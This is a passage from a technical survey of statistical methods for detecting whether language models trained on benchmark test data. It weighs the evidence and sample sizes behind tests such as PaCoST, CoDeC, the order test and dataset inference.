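4. subtracts the confidence on the rewording from the confidence on the original;
5. applies a paired t-test and suspects the benchmark if the p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) is below 0.05.

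Step 3 is needed because their fine-tuned Llama always gave its chosen letter a probability near 1, so comparing those probabilities directly would show almost no difference.

The PaCoST paper tested the method on that Llama model and on a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned in the same way. The 1,000 training questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge released after both models. PaCoST flagged those questions in both models, with p-values of about 0.00000006 and 0.0002. It did not flag 400 WMDP questions outside the training data (p-values of 0.92 and 0.75), and it still worked with samples of 100. Because the models had learned to predict only the answers, PaCoST detected a kind of training that LogProber and other scores based on the question cannot.

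The rewordings were not quite neutral, however. If a model is equally confident on both versions, its p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over five random seeds, the original Llama produced values of 0.73 to 0.98 on the questions later used for fine-tuning and 0.92 to 0.99 on the others. This suggests it was slightly more confident on the rewordings, though the five runs used the same questions and are not independent. A bias in that direction would hide light contamination. Human annotators also rejected about a tenth of the rewordings they checked, either because the meaning had changed or because the text was still the same as the original.

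Zhang, Lin and Wan then applied PaCoST to ten open-weight models and six benchmarks, using 400 questions from each benchmark, and concluded that almost every model and benchmark was suspect. The p-value was below 0.05 in 24 of the 60 tests, and only one model had no such result. If every model were clean, about three tests would fall below 0.05 by chance. The paper does not describe a correction for running so many tests. A strict correction, which divides 0.05 by 60, leaves seven significant results, spread over five models and all six benchmarks. Chance therefore does not explain all the low p-values, but the conclusion that almost every model is suspect depends on the uncorrected threshold.

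Contamination may not explain it either. WinoGrande sentences depend on resolving one ambiguous reference, and HellaSwag items ask for the best ending to an unfinished passage. A 7-billion-parameter model could easily damage such items while rewording them, and the annotators checked only the WMDP rewordings. But damaged rewordings should lower the confidence of most models, yet the p-values on HellaSwag ranged from less than one in a trillion to 0.63. The published wording evidently raised some models' confidence much more than others', as uneven contamination would.

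A low p-value also does not mean that contamination raised the benchmark score by much. With 400 pairs, an average difference of only 8 per cent of the standard deviation is enough to give a p-value of 0.05.

### The zero-CoT probe: new numbers and no reasoning

PaCoST's rewordings keep the original answer, so a model that has memorised the answer may give it for both versions. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the numbers as well. In one GSM8K problem, Jack has a 12-inch stack of 6 books with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. In the altered version, Emily has a 15-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 90 pages to the inch, so the average is 270 pages.

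Changing the numbers in a problem did not reveal that a model had trained on the original when the model could write out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Lan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on problems from GSM8K's training portion, which its developers had included in the training data. It solved 95.8 per cent of the published problems and 96.2 per cent of the altered ones. It gave the tokens of the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 on the published problems and 0.89 on the altered ones. These results are close to those of model A in the invented example, but this model was known to have trained on the published problems.

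Lan and colleagues therefore prevent the model from reasoning. In their zero-CoT probe, the auditor:

1. has one language model write an altered version of each problem, with a new setting and numbers of similar size, and keeps it only if two other models agree that its solution is correct;
2. forces the audited model to answer both versions at once, either by starting its reply with "The final answer is" or, for a closed model, by instructing it to give only the answer;
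3. compares accuracy on the two versions or, with more access, the probability of the correct answer;
4. tests whether the model did significantly better on the published problems.

These are the percentages of problems that two models solved without reasoning. GSM1K is a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, published after both models' training cut-offs.

| Model and problems | In training data? | Published | Reworded, same numbers | Altered numbers |
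|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | Yes | 45.8 | 42.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | Yes | 53.1 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | Yes | 29.8 | 27.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | Yes | 37.1 | 30.0 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | No | 23.5 | not tested | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | No | 16.0 | not tested | 21.5 |

Most of the advantage survived rewording but disappeared with new numbers, as expected if the models had learned to go straight from a question's content to its answer. The probe should therefore also detect training on reworded copies. Lan and colleagues confirmed this by training Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each problem in half of Omni-MATH, first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Without reasoning, the model solved 26.1 per cent of the original problems in that half and 17.5 per cent of their altered versions. In the other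 half, the figures were 13.8 and 12.3 per cent. The model therefore also did better on altered problems in the half it had trained on. Unless that half was easier from the start, training helped with the altered problems too, and the gap between original and altered scores understates its effect.

Lan and colleagues take the equal scores with full reasoning as proof that the altered problems are equally hard. That argument is weak, because scores of 96 per cent on both sets leave almost no room for a difference to appear. Numbers that divide neatly could make a published problem easier to answer immediately without affecting a model that works step by step. The results on GSM1K and the untouched half of Omni-MATH are better evidence, because the same procedure produced no significant gap there. However, the GSM1K test seems to have been small. Its percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which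 fits 200 problems rather than the 500 that Lan and colleagues describe.

They also convert the p-value into a "Contamination Confidence" between 0.5 and 1:

BF = 1 / (−e · p · ln p), confidence = BF / (BF + 1), for p below about 0.37.

BF is the largest factor by which the result could favour contamination under their assumptions. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. The formula assumes even odds of contamination before the test, and the confidence is an upper limit under that assumption. The confidence does not measure how severe the contamination is, although they suggest it does. A gap of about ten percentage points gave a confidence of 0.58 with 50 problems and 1.00 with 1,000.

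The test's results depend heavily on whether an auditor can see the model's probabilities or only its answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 34.0 per cent of the published problems and 32.4 per cent of the altered ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But it gave the correct answer a clearly higher probability on the published problems (0.33 against 0.26), a difference that an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed.

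Among closed models, GPT-4o scored 38.0 per cent on MATH-500 and 32.9 per cent on the altered version, while GPT-5.1 scored 39.6 and 37.6 per cent. Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI filtered GPT-5.1's training data more thoroughly, but a two-point gap is too imprecise to establish that. Anyone auditing a closed model also has to trust that it answered without reasoning.

### CoDeC: another example in front

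The auditor can also leave the problem unchanged and vary the text before it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, do this with CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. For each item in a dataset, the auditor measures the average log-probability of its tokens, puts another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front, and measures the same tokens again. The score for the dataset is

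CoDeC = (number of items whose average log-probability falls) / (number of items).

An example from an unfamiliar dataset should help the model by showing it the format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and Zawalski and colleagues argue that the extra text also disrupts its recall of the item. They treat scores above 80 per cent as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60 per cent as no evidence.

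Zawalski and colleagues' main test used 13 models with known training data. CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from other datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.90 for the zlib ratio and 0.79 for min-k%. These AUCs are for whole datasets, so they cannot be compared with the AUCs for single texts in earlier experiments. The datasets used in training were also mostly large, varied collections such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages, whereas the others included many benchmarks with a uniform format, for which an example is especially helpful. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that varied datasets can score up to 60 per cent even when a model has not trained on them.

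Fine-tuning is a fairer test because the dataset stays the same. Fine-tuning four models on one dataset at a time raised the score for that dataset above 90 per cent in every case. GSM8K allows another good comparison, since Qwen2.5's developers trained on its training portion and removed problems that overlapped heavily with its test portion.

| Qwen2.5 model | CoDeC, GSM8K training portion | CoDeC, GSM8K test portion |
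|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 99% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 68% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 16% |
| 72 billion | 45% | 11% |

CoDeC ranked the two portions correctly at every size, but the 80 per cent threshold would have flagged only the smallest model. Zawalski and colleagues attribute large models' lower scores to less reliance on memorisation. Large models may also make better use of an example, which would lower their scores however much they had memorised.

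A high CoDeC score shows that a model is familiar with a kind of problem, but not that the test items themselves were in its training data. A Pythia model fine-tuned on part of MMLU also had high CoDeC scores on questions from the rest of MMLU. Developers can create this familiarity legitimately by training on a benchmark's official training split. In at least one audit, CoDeC could not distinguish between a benchmark's splits at all.

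The assumption that an example helps on unfamiliar text also fails for some models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 per cent on every dataset. Its training for conversation had made it so poor at continuing ordinary text that its confidence fell even when the preceding text was identical to the item. Llama 3.1-8B scored 62 per cent on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, although its 30 problems give only a rough estimate.

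OLMo-Detect found the opposite result, as placing an unseen GSM8K problem before problems from the training data made them easier to predict. By CoDeC's reasoning, the model's confidence should have fallen. One possible explanation is that the OLMo-Detect texts included worked solutions. Zawalski and colleagues recommend scoring only the question, because added labels such as "Answer:" lower CoDeC scores even for data the model has trained on.

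### The order test: the same items, shuffled

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares a benchmark with a copy whose items are in a different order. Developers usually publish a benchmark as a file with a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. A model that never saw the file should not consistently assign a higher probability to the published order. The model's ability cannot explain such a difference, because both versions contain exactly the same problems and are therefore equally hard.

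In the simplest version, the auditor joins the items into one text, measures its log-probability, and repeats this for m random shuffles. Then

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and reaching much lower values would take a huge amount of computation. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the benchmark into shards of neighbouring items. Within each shard, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then apply a t-test to the differences. This version can produce extremely low p-values even when the differences are small, as long as they consistently favour the published order.

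Both versions limit false positives. If the auditor flags benchmarks with a p-value below 0.05, the simple version flags at most 5 per cent of clean ones, and the sharded version approaches the same rate as the number of shards grows. None of the other tests in this section has such a guarantee. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely before anyone fixed one.

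To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. Most of the sets had about 1,000 items. The researchers shuffled each set before inserting it, so exchangeability held. The sharded test gave p-values near zero for every set with at least ten copies and sometimes detected a set with only two.

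Real benchmarks may not be exchangeable. If a file groups several questions about the same passage, a model will find the published order more probable because related text helps it predict what follows. This could affect the results of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which compares models across many languages and applied the order test to models with 7 billion parameters. It reports contamination in every model except the base version of Google's Gemma, at a strict threshold of 0.001. One of the benchmarks it lists, XQuAD, has several questions for each passage. A strict threshold reduces errors due to chance but does not help if the order was never random. Shuffling whole groups of related questions would have been a better test.

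Oren and colleagues used the order test to audit four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The test detects only a narrow kind of exposure, so this result does not contradict the PaCoST audit. If a developer shuffles the problems before fine-tuning, or if the training data contains them one at a time on different web pages, the model cannot learn their published order. The test will usually miss reworded copies too. It also requires the log-probabilities of long supplied texts, which the main interfaces to closed models no longer provide.

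### Completing a problem from its first part

All these tests infer memorisation from a difference in scores. An auditor can instead check directly whether the model reproduces the published text, as Wu and colleagues did with MATH-500. They ran the same completion test on other benchmarks, giving the model different fractions of each question and using greedy decoding without a chat template. The matched counterpart is a newer set of problems in a similar style. These are the percentages of questions that each model completed exactly.

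| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Given 60% | Given 40% | Llama 3.1-8B, given 80% | Given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |

The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams are the most closely matched pair because they come from the same competition. Given 60 per cent of each question, the Qwen model completed 6 of the 30 questions from 2024 and none of the 30 from 2025, which were published after the model's release. If the two exams were equally easy to complete, a split this uneven in favour of 2024 would occur about 1 per cent of the time. MATH-500 provides much stronger evidence because it has far more problems.

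A completion test is less reliable when the prompt includes too much of the question. Given the first 80 per cent, both models completed some AIME 2025 questions that they could not have seen, probably because the remaining words were a stock ending. A completion rate at 80 per cent therefore needs to be compared with the rate on a newer set of questions, while at 60 per cent almost any exact match is suspicious.

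Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60 per cent of each question, the Qwen model reached the right answer on 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems and 2.0 per cent of LiveMathBench problems. This is stronger evidence that the model had seen the questions than that it had memorised the answers, since it may have completed each question and then solved it.

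Reworded copies weaken the test considerably. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40 per cent of GSM8K problems it had trained on and took the best of 16 completions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average overlap with the real text was 0.55 for the original wording and 0.21 for reworded versions.

### N-gram coverage: comparing samples with the source

Exact matching ignores a continuation that is nearly right. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* allows for partial matches. The auditor gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 or 100 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half each one contains:

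coverage = (tokens of the real text inside a run of at least L tokens that also appears in the sample) / (tokens of the real text).

If the real text has 20 tokens, a sample reproduces 12 of them in one unbroken run, and L is 5, the coverage is 0.6. The auditor keeps the highest coverage among the samples because a model is unlikely to reproduce an unseen text closely by accident.

CDD compares a model's samples with its own greedy answer rather than with the published wording. Samples can match the greedy answer for reasons other than memorisation, such as a standard solution or a fixed style. They will match the published wording only if the model gives that wording a higher probability than every equally good alternative, and the ability to solve the problem does not explain that difference.

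Completing a question word for word can be much stronger evidence of training than giving consistent answers. Suppose, using invented rates, that an able model gives nearly the same answer each time on 60 per cent of problems it has never seen and on 90 per cent of those it has trained on. Such consistency multiplies the odds that it trained on a given problem by only 1.5. Suppose it also completes an unseen question word for word once in 1,000 attempts, but a question from its training data 40 per cent of the time. An exact completion then multiplies the odds by 400. This advantage shrinks when the original text is what any competent writer would produce, such as the one-line solution to HumanEval's problem 122.

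Failure to reproduce a text is much weaker evidence, because models train on much text that they cannot recite. N-gram coverage had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.54 for four Pythia models on random members and non-members from the Pile, slightly below the 0.54 to 0.56 for average loss. N-gram coverage did better on other collections, but differences between the texts probably explain part of the improvement. For GPT-4o, its AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were new Wikipedia articles and 0.55 when they were new versions of the member articles.

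## What a positive or negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 problems, 100 of which were in the model's training data. The detector flags 20 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, which gives 20 correct flags and 45 false ones. Only 20 of the 65 flagged problems, or 31 per cent, were in the training data. If the detector caught 90 of the 100, with the same rate of false alarms, the figure would be 67 per cent.

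The general rule is

odds after a flag = odds before × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

The odds before the test are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The weaker detector multiplies them by 4 and the stronger one by 18. The next table repeats the calculation for other error rates, always assuming that one problem in ten is a member.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flagged problems that are members | Unflagged problems that are members |
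|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 13% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 15% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 69% | 9.8% |

A negative result from the weaker detector is worth almost nothing, since it lowers the chance that a problem is a member only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. The last row shows why *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting how many members a detector catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1 per cent of non-members. When a detector catches 2 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members, its flags are right slightly more often than when it catches 90 per cent of members and wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-members.

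The reliability of a flag also depends on the share of problems that were members. If half of them were, 80 per cent of the weaker detector's flags would be right. Auditors rarely know this share, because finding it is usually the purpose of the audit.

### Error rates on the audited model

Researchers measure a detector's error rates on models whose training data they know, but the rates may differ on the model an auditor needs to test. If the false-positive rate on that model is 15 per cent instead of 5, a flag from the weaker detector raises the chance that a problem was in the training data only from 10 to 13 per cent.

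A detector's false positive rate is the chance that it would flag a problem if the developer had trained the same model without that problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure this rate for a commercial model, because outsiders cannot retrain the model without the problem. The usual substitute is to run the detector on other problems that the model cannot have seen and count how many it flags.

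A false-positive rate measured on other unseen texts can be badly wrong for the text being tested. In an example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, randomness in training gives one text a 50 per cent chance of being very predictable to a model that never trained on it, while every other unseen text is unpredictable to that model. A detector that flags predictable texts therefore has a false-positive rate of 50 per cent on that text, but an auditor who measures the rate on the other texts gets zero.

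That case is extreme, but a milder version is likely with benchmarks. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that detectors that correctly flag training examples often also flag similar examples the model never saw. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) warns that training on a benchmark's training set might therefore make probability-based detectors flag its test set, even if the model never saw it. An auditor who measured false alarms on unrelated new problems would miss this error.

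Zhang, Das and colleagues propose designs that avoid the difficulty. Before publishing a benchmark, its creators could draw a random string from a list of N candidates and include it in the file. If a model did not train on the file, the published string is no more likely than any other to rank among the k candidates to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the false-positive rate is at most k/N. With 1,000 candidates, counting a rank in the top ten as positive gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. A positive result shows exposure to the file, but not that the model memorised any solutions, and the test cannot be applied to a benchmark that is already public.

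They also suggest putting a random statistical watermark in the published text and testing for verbatim extraction. Extraction is convincing when the passage is long and unpredictable and the prompt does not supply it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found striking cases in base models, which have had no post-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it keep writing after its answer, and counted the other test items it reproduced in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, including the misspelling "examble" in one problem, which programming skill does not explain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 per cent.

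Even exact matches need to be checked for causes other than memorisation. All four models tested reproduced 13 to 14 per cent of WinoGrande, which consists of paired sentences that differ in one word. A model given one sentence can write the other, so Qin and colleagues do not count these matches as leaks. None of the four reproduced a complete MATH-500 item, but this does not rule out memorisation, since a different prompt might have produced one.

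### Pooling weak scores over a benchmark

An auditor who cannot judge single problems may still be able to judge a whole benchmark. In dataset inference, the method that Maini and colleagues proposed, the auditor:

1. takes the suspect texts and a comparison set that the model cannot have seen, drawn from the same distribution, and splits each set in two;
2. computes 52 scores for every text in the first halves, including perplexity, min-k%, the zlib ratio and the effect of adding typos;
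3. fits a linear regression that predicts from these scores which set a text came from, so that the scores that work best on this kind of text get the most weight;
4. applies the regression to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members on average.

Averaging over many texts makes weak scores useful. If the combined score has an AUC of 0.55 and is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, members and non-members differ by 0.18 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.045 standard deviations, so the difference is about four standard errors.

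Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models and the 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts per group, it detected the training data in every subset at their threshold of p < 0.1. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. It gave no false positives when they compared two groups of held-out texts.

The lack of false alarms is only limited evidence that the tests are reliable. Each test was repeated with ten random splits, and the p-values were combined as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This formula turns ten p-values of 0.05 into 0.40, so chance alone will almost never produce a combined value below 0.1. The comparison also used two random parts of one held-out set, which have the same distribution, so it could not show whether false alarms occur when the sets' distributions differ.

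Finding a comparison set is the hard part. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author could use unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues reply that final versions differ from drafts, and that publication changes what a model learns from other pages. If J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, a model that never trained on the books would still prefer "Harry Potter" to the rejected names, because so many other pages mention him.

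This second objection is weaker for benchmarks than for copyright disputes. If a forum page repeats a published problem with its solution, training on that page is contamination too. The best comparison set for a benchmark would be a random part of it that its creators never released.

### How many problems an audit needs

Shihab and colleagues ask how large an audit must be before a negative result means anything. They treat the scores from a partly contaminated benchmark as a mixture,

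Q = (1 − a)·P₀ + a·P₁,

where a is the fraction of problems that the model trained on, P₀ is the distribution of scores for clean problems and P₁ the distribution for seen ones. If seen and clean problems differ by Δ in average score, the benchmark's average shifts by only aΔ. They define a detector's efficacy as

e = |Δ| / (standard deviation of clean scores).

Over m problems, the benchmark's average score then lies a·e·√m standard errors from the clean average. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent and detect contamination 80 per cent of the time, the auditor needs this distance to be about 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486. Solving for m gives

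m ≈ (2.486 / (a·e))².

If the scores are normal with equal variance in both groups, the efficacy is e = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.65 gives an efficacy of about 0.55. About 21 problems are then enough if the model trained on all of them, but about 2,100 are needed if it trained on a tenth of them. The fraction is squared in the formula, so cutting it to a tenth requires a hundred times as many problems.

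An AUC of 0.65 is too high for ordinary pre-training text, where Fu and colleagues, among others, measured AUCs close to 0.5 for perplexity, but too low for GSM8K in the larger OLMo 2 models. The next table applies the formula to several benchmarks and gives the smallest contaminated fraction that an audit would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Benchmark | Problems | AUC 0.55 | AUC 0.65 | AUC 0.90 |
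|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | none | 83% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents | 66 | none | 56% | 17% |
| HumanEval | 164 | none | 36% | 11% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 63% | 20% | 6% |
| GSM8K, test portion | 1,319 | 39% | 13% | 4% |
| MATH, test set | 5,000 | 20% | 6% | 2% |

"None" means that the audit would probably miss contamination even if it affected every problem. If a tenth of the problems in MATH-500 were contaminated, an audit with an AUC of 0.65 would miss it about two times in three.

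These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. In practice the auditor estimates it from n clean problems, which reduces the effective sample size from m, the number of benchmark problems, to 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 250 clean problems, the 500 problems of MATH-500 have an effective sample size of 167, and the smallest detectable fraction at an AUC of 0.65 rises from 20 to 35 per cent. A larger benchmark would not help much, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the 250 clean problems.

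The model also assumes that training on some problems leaves the scores of the others unchanged. But when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on half of MuSR, its accuracy on the other half changed too. If a detector's scores on the untouched half change in the same way, an auditor who used that half as the clean set could miss the contamination entirely.

Shihab and colleagues tested the formula and found that it fails for small samples. They paired each of six small models with Wikipedia text and with news text, split 1,400 texts at random and trained each model further on half of them. Nine of the 12 combinations passed checks that the two halves were comparable. For a benchmark with a fifth of its texts contaminated, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts. Audits of that size detected contamination between 1 and 74 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent.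 In the median case, the formula gave about 59 per cent of the number of texts needed.

Efficacy stayed fairly stable between samples in most cases, so the researchers suspect that the formula's errors come from its normal approximation, which is least accurate when samples are small. The figure of 21 problems is in the range where the formula failed. The formula did better with larger samples. In one experiment it recommended 208 to 371 items, and audits reached 80 per cent detection by 256 to 512 items, though the researchers tested only sizes that doubled at each step.

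The replacement for the formula was to simulate the planned test on texts known to be in or absent from the model's training data, and to increase the sample until the simulated test succeeded often enough. In eight of the nine combinations, this gave detection rates of 79 to 92 per cent. In the ninth, the simulated test never reached the target, so the method produced no sample size. The formula had given a sample size of 22 texts for that combination, which led to a detection rate of 1 per cent. An outside auditor of a closed model can seldom use the simulation method, because it requires texts that the model is known to have trained on.

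Shihab and colleagues also derived a guaranteed lower limit on the contaminated fraction. A limit above zero would be trustworthy evidence of contamination, but a limit of zero does not show whether any items are contaminated. The limit never rose above zero in their experiments, and they estimate that establishing contamination of 10 to 20 per cent would take groups of about 3,500 to 79,000 items.

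A statement that an audit found no contamination is therefore nearly worthless without details of the audit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that auditors record what kind of contamination they looked for, what access they had, which data they used to calibrate the detector, how they analysed false positives, and how long the benchmark had been public before the model's training cut-off. The detector's efficacy and the number of problems belong on that list too.

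### Traces left by different kinds of copy

How well these measures detect memorisation depends on what the model trained on. Shihab and colleagues further trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on general text, to which they added four copies each of up to 200 SQuAD questions. They held out 200 other questions. Separate runs used exact questions and answers, paraphrased questions, questions with shuffled words, or answers alone.

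For each of five random seeds, they also trained a matching clean model on the same general text without the SQuAD items. They measured the gap in average loss between inserted and held-out questions, then subtracted the same gap in the clean model. The last column below uses this difference as e in the formula, for a benchmark in which a tenth of the problems are contaminated.

| Inserted text | Gap after subtraction, in standard deviations | Problems needed |
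|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 610 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.70 | about 1,260 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | about 3,190 |
| Answer alone | −0.01 | no detectable gap |

Exact copies left the strongest trace in all five seeds. Paraphrases also left a substantial trace, but the comparison with exact copies is not quite fair because the researchers could insert only the 138 paraphrases that passed their checks.

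Before the subtraction, training on answers alone also seemed to have a detectable effect, with an efficacy of 0.19. But the clean twins, which had not trained on any of the inserted text, showed the same gap, so the apparent signal was drift, a difference between the two sets of questions that arose without exposure. An auditor without a clean twin might have reported it as contamination. The result covers one small model and one benchmark, and a detector based on the model's answers might have done better.

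### Three methods on realistic audits

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference, a variant called post-hoc dataset inference, and CoDeC, which checks whether a preceding example lowers the model's confidence. They used 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 and specialised medical and Polish models. Only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. Adding up their tables by method gives:

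| Method | Correct outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

Judging by the tables, the model had not trained on the data in 96 of the 144 cases, so an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Dataset inference was right 73 per cent of the time, which is unimpressive by comparison. It detected 23 of the 48 cases of real training and raised 14 false alarms. At those rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of training by about 3.3 and a negative one by about 0.6. These figures are rough because many of the cases involve the same data and different sizes of one model.

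All 14 false alarms came from three datasets. Two were the training portions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic. Dataset inference flagged both in all three sizes of OLMo 2 tested, although Zarzecki and colleagues say that the developers had used neither. The method compared each training portion with the same benchmark's test portion, and the researchers suspect that it detected a difference between the two in difficulty, style or construction. The third dataset was preference-training data for the Polish models.

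The misses were just as systematic. Dataset inference failed to detect Common Crawl web text in all four Pythia models and the training portion of MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on GSM8K's training portion, because dataset inference did not flag it and the CoDeC scores were low. But dataset inference missed more than half of the known cases, so its negative result gives little support to that conclusion.

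Post-hoc dataset inference replaces the missing comparison set with artificial text. The auditor trains a small generator on part of the suspect data and has it write new endings for the rest. The auditor then uses two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones, one using only the text and the other using both the text and the audited model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the auditor concludes that the model was trained on the real text.

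When the generator was trained on only 2,000 texts, the text-only classifier could recognise its output with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so the model's scores could add little. In the Pile experiment, the method then missed all 16 cases of training and raised four false alarms, getting 12 of 32 cases right. It got 23 right with a generator trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, but most benchmarks are too small to supply that much text.

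CoDeC failed for a different reason. In the Pile experiment it flagged every training portion and every held-out portion, so exactly half of its answers were correct. OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K, but the training portion's score fell from 86 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 17 per cent for the 13-billion one. In the two larger models, the test portion scored higher than the training portion, the opposite of what Zawalski and colleagues found in Qwen2.5. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers, not to certify a particular benchmark.

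### Exposure and score inflation

People usually audit a benchmark because they want to know whether they can trust its score. Detecting exposure does not answer that. If training on some problems does not affect the others,

inflation = fraction of problems exposed × average gain in accuracy on those problems.

Suppose a model trained on 80 per cent of a benchmark's problems but would have solved 95 per cent of those anyway. Its score is inflated by at most 4 percentage points. If another model trained on only 10 per cent of the problems in a harder benchmark, and would otherwise have solved a fifth of those, its score could be inflated by as much as 8 points, although the exposure would be much harder to detect.

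A little contamination can also change a model's probabilities without noticeably changing its score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding a single copy of the MATH test set to the training data lowered the loss on its reference solutions, in almost all their models, below the limit they extrapolated for clean training. Accuracy stayed near that of clean models until the training data contained more than about ten copies. Perplexity might therefore correctly reveal contamination in a model whose score is not inflated, at least in models as small as these.

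The effect of heavy exposure varies widely. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) fine-tuned models on test problems, and with its intensive recipe the gain in accuracy ranged from 1.9 to 78.7 per cent.

Qin and colleagues try to correct scores for exposure by marking every reproduced item as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, this lowers ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base falls only from 78.0 to 76.5. The correction can err in either direction, so ERNIE's drop of 16.6 points is not a measure of how much exposure inflated its score. On HumanEval the correction takes ERNIE from 100 per cent to 3.7, though a modern model would surely have solved many of those simple exercises without having seen them. The correction also leaves full credit for any leaked item that the model did not reproduce.

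*ConStat* (2024) estimates inflation directly by comparing a model's benchmark score with its performance on a matched benchmark, using other models to allow for differences between the benchmarks. Among well-known models, it found four cases in which performance did not carry over to new problems of the same kind, with estimated effects of 3 to 8 per cent. One was Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, where Meta had reported contamination. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the matched benchmark, and the method does not identify which problems the model saw.
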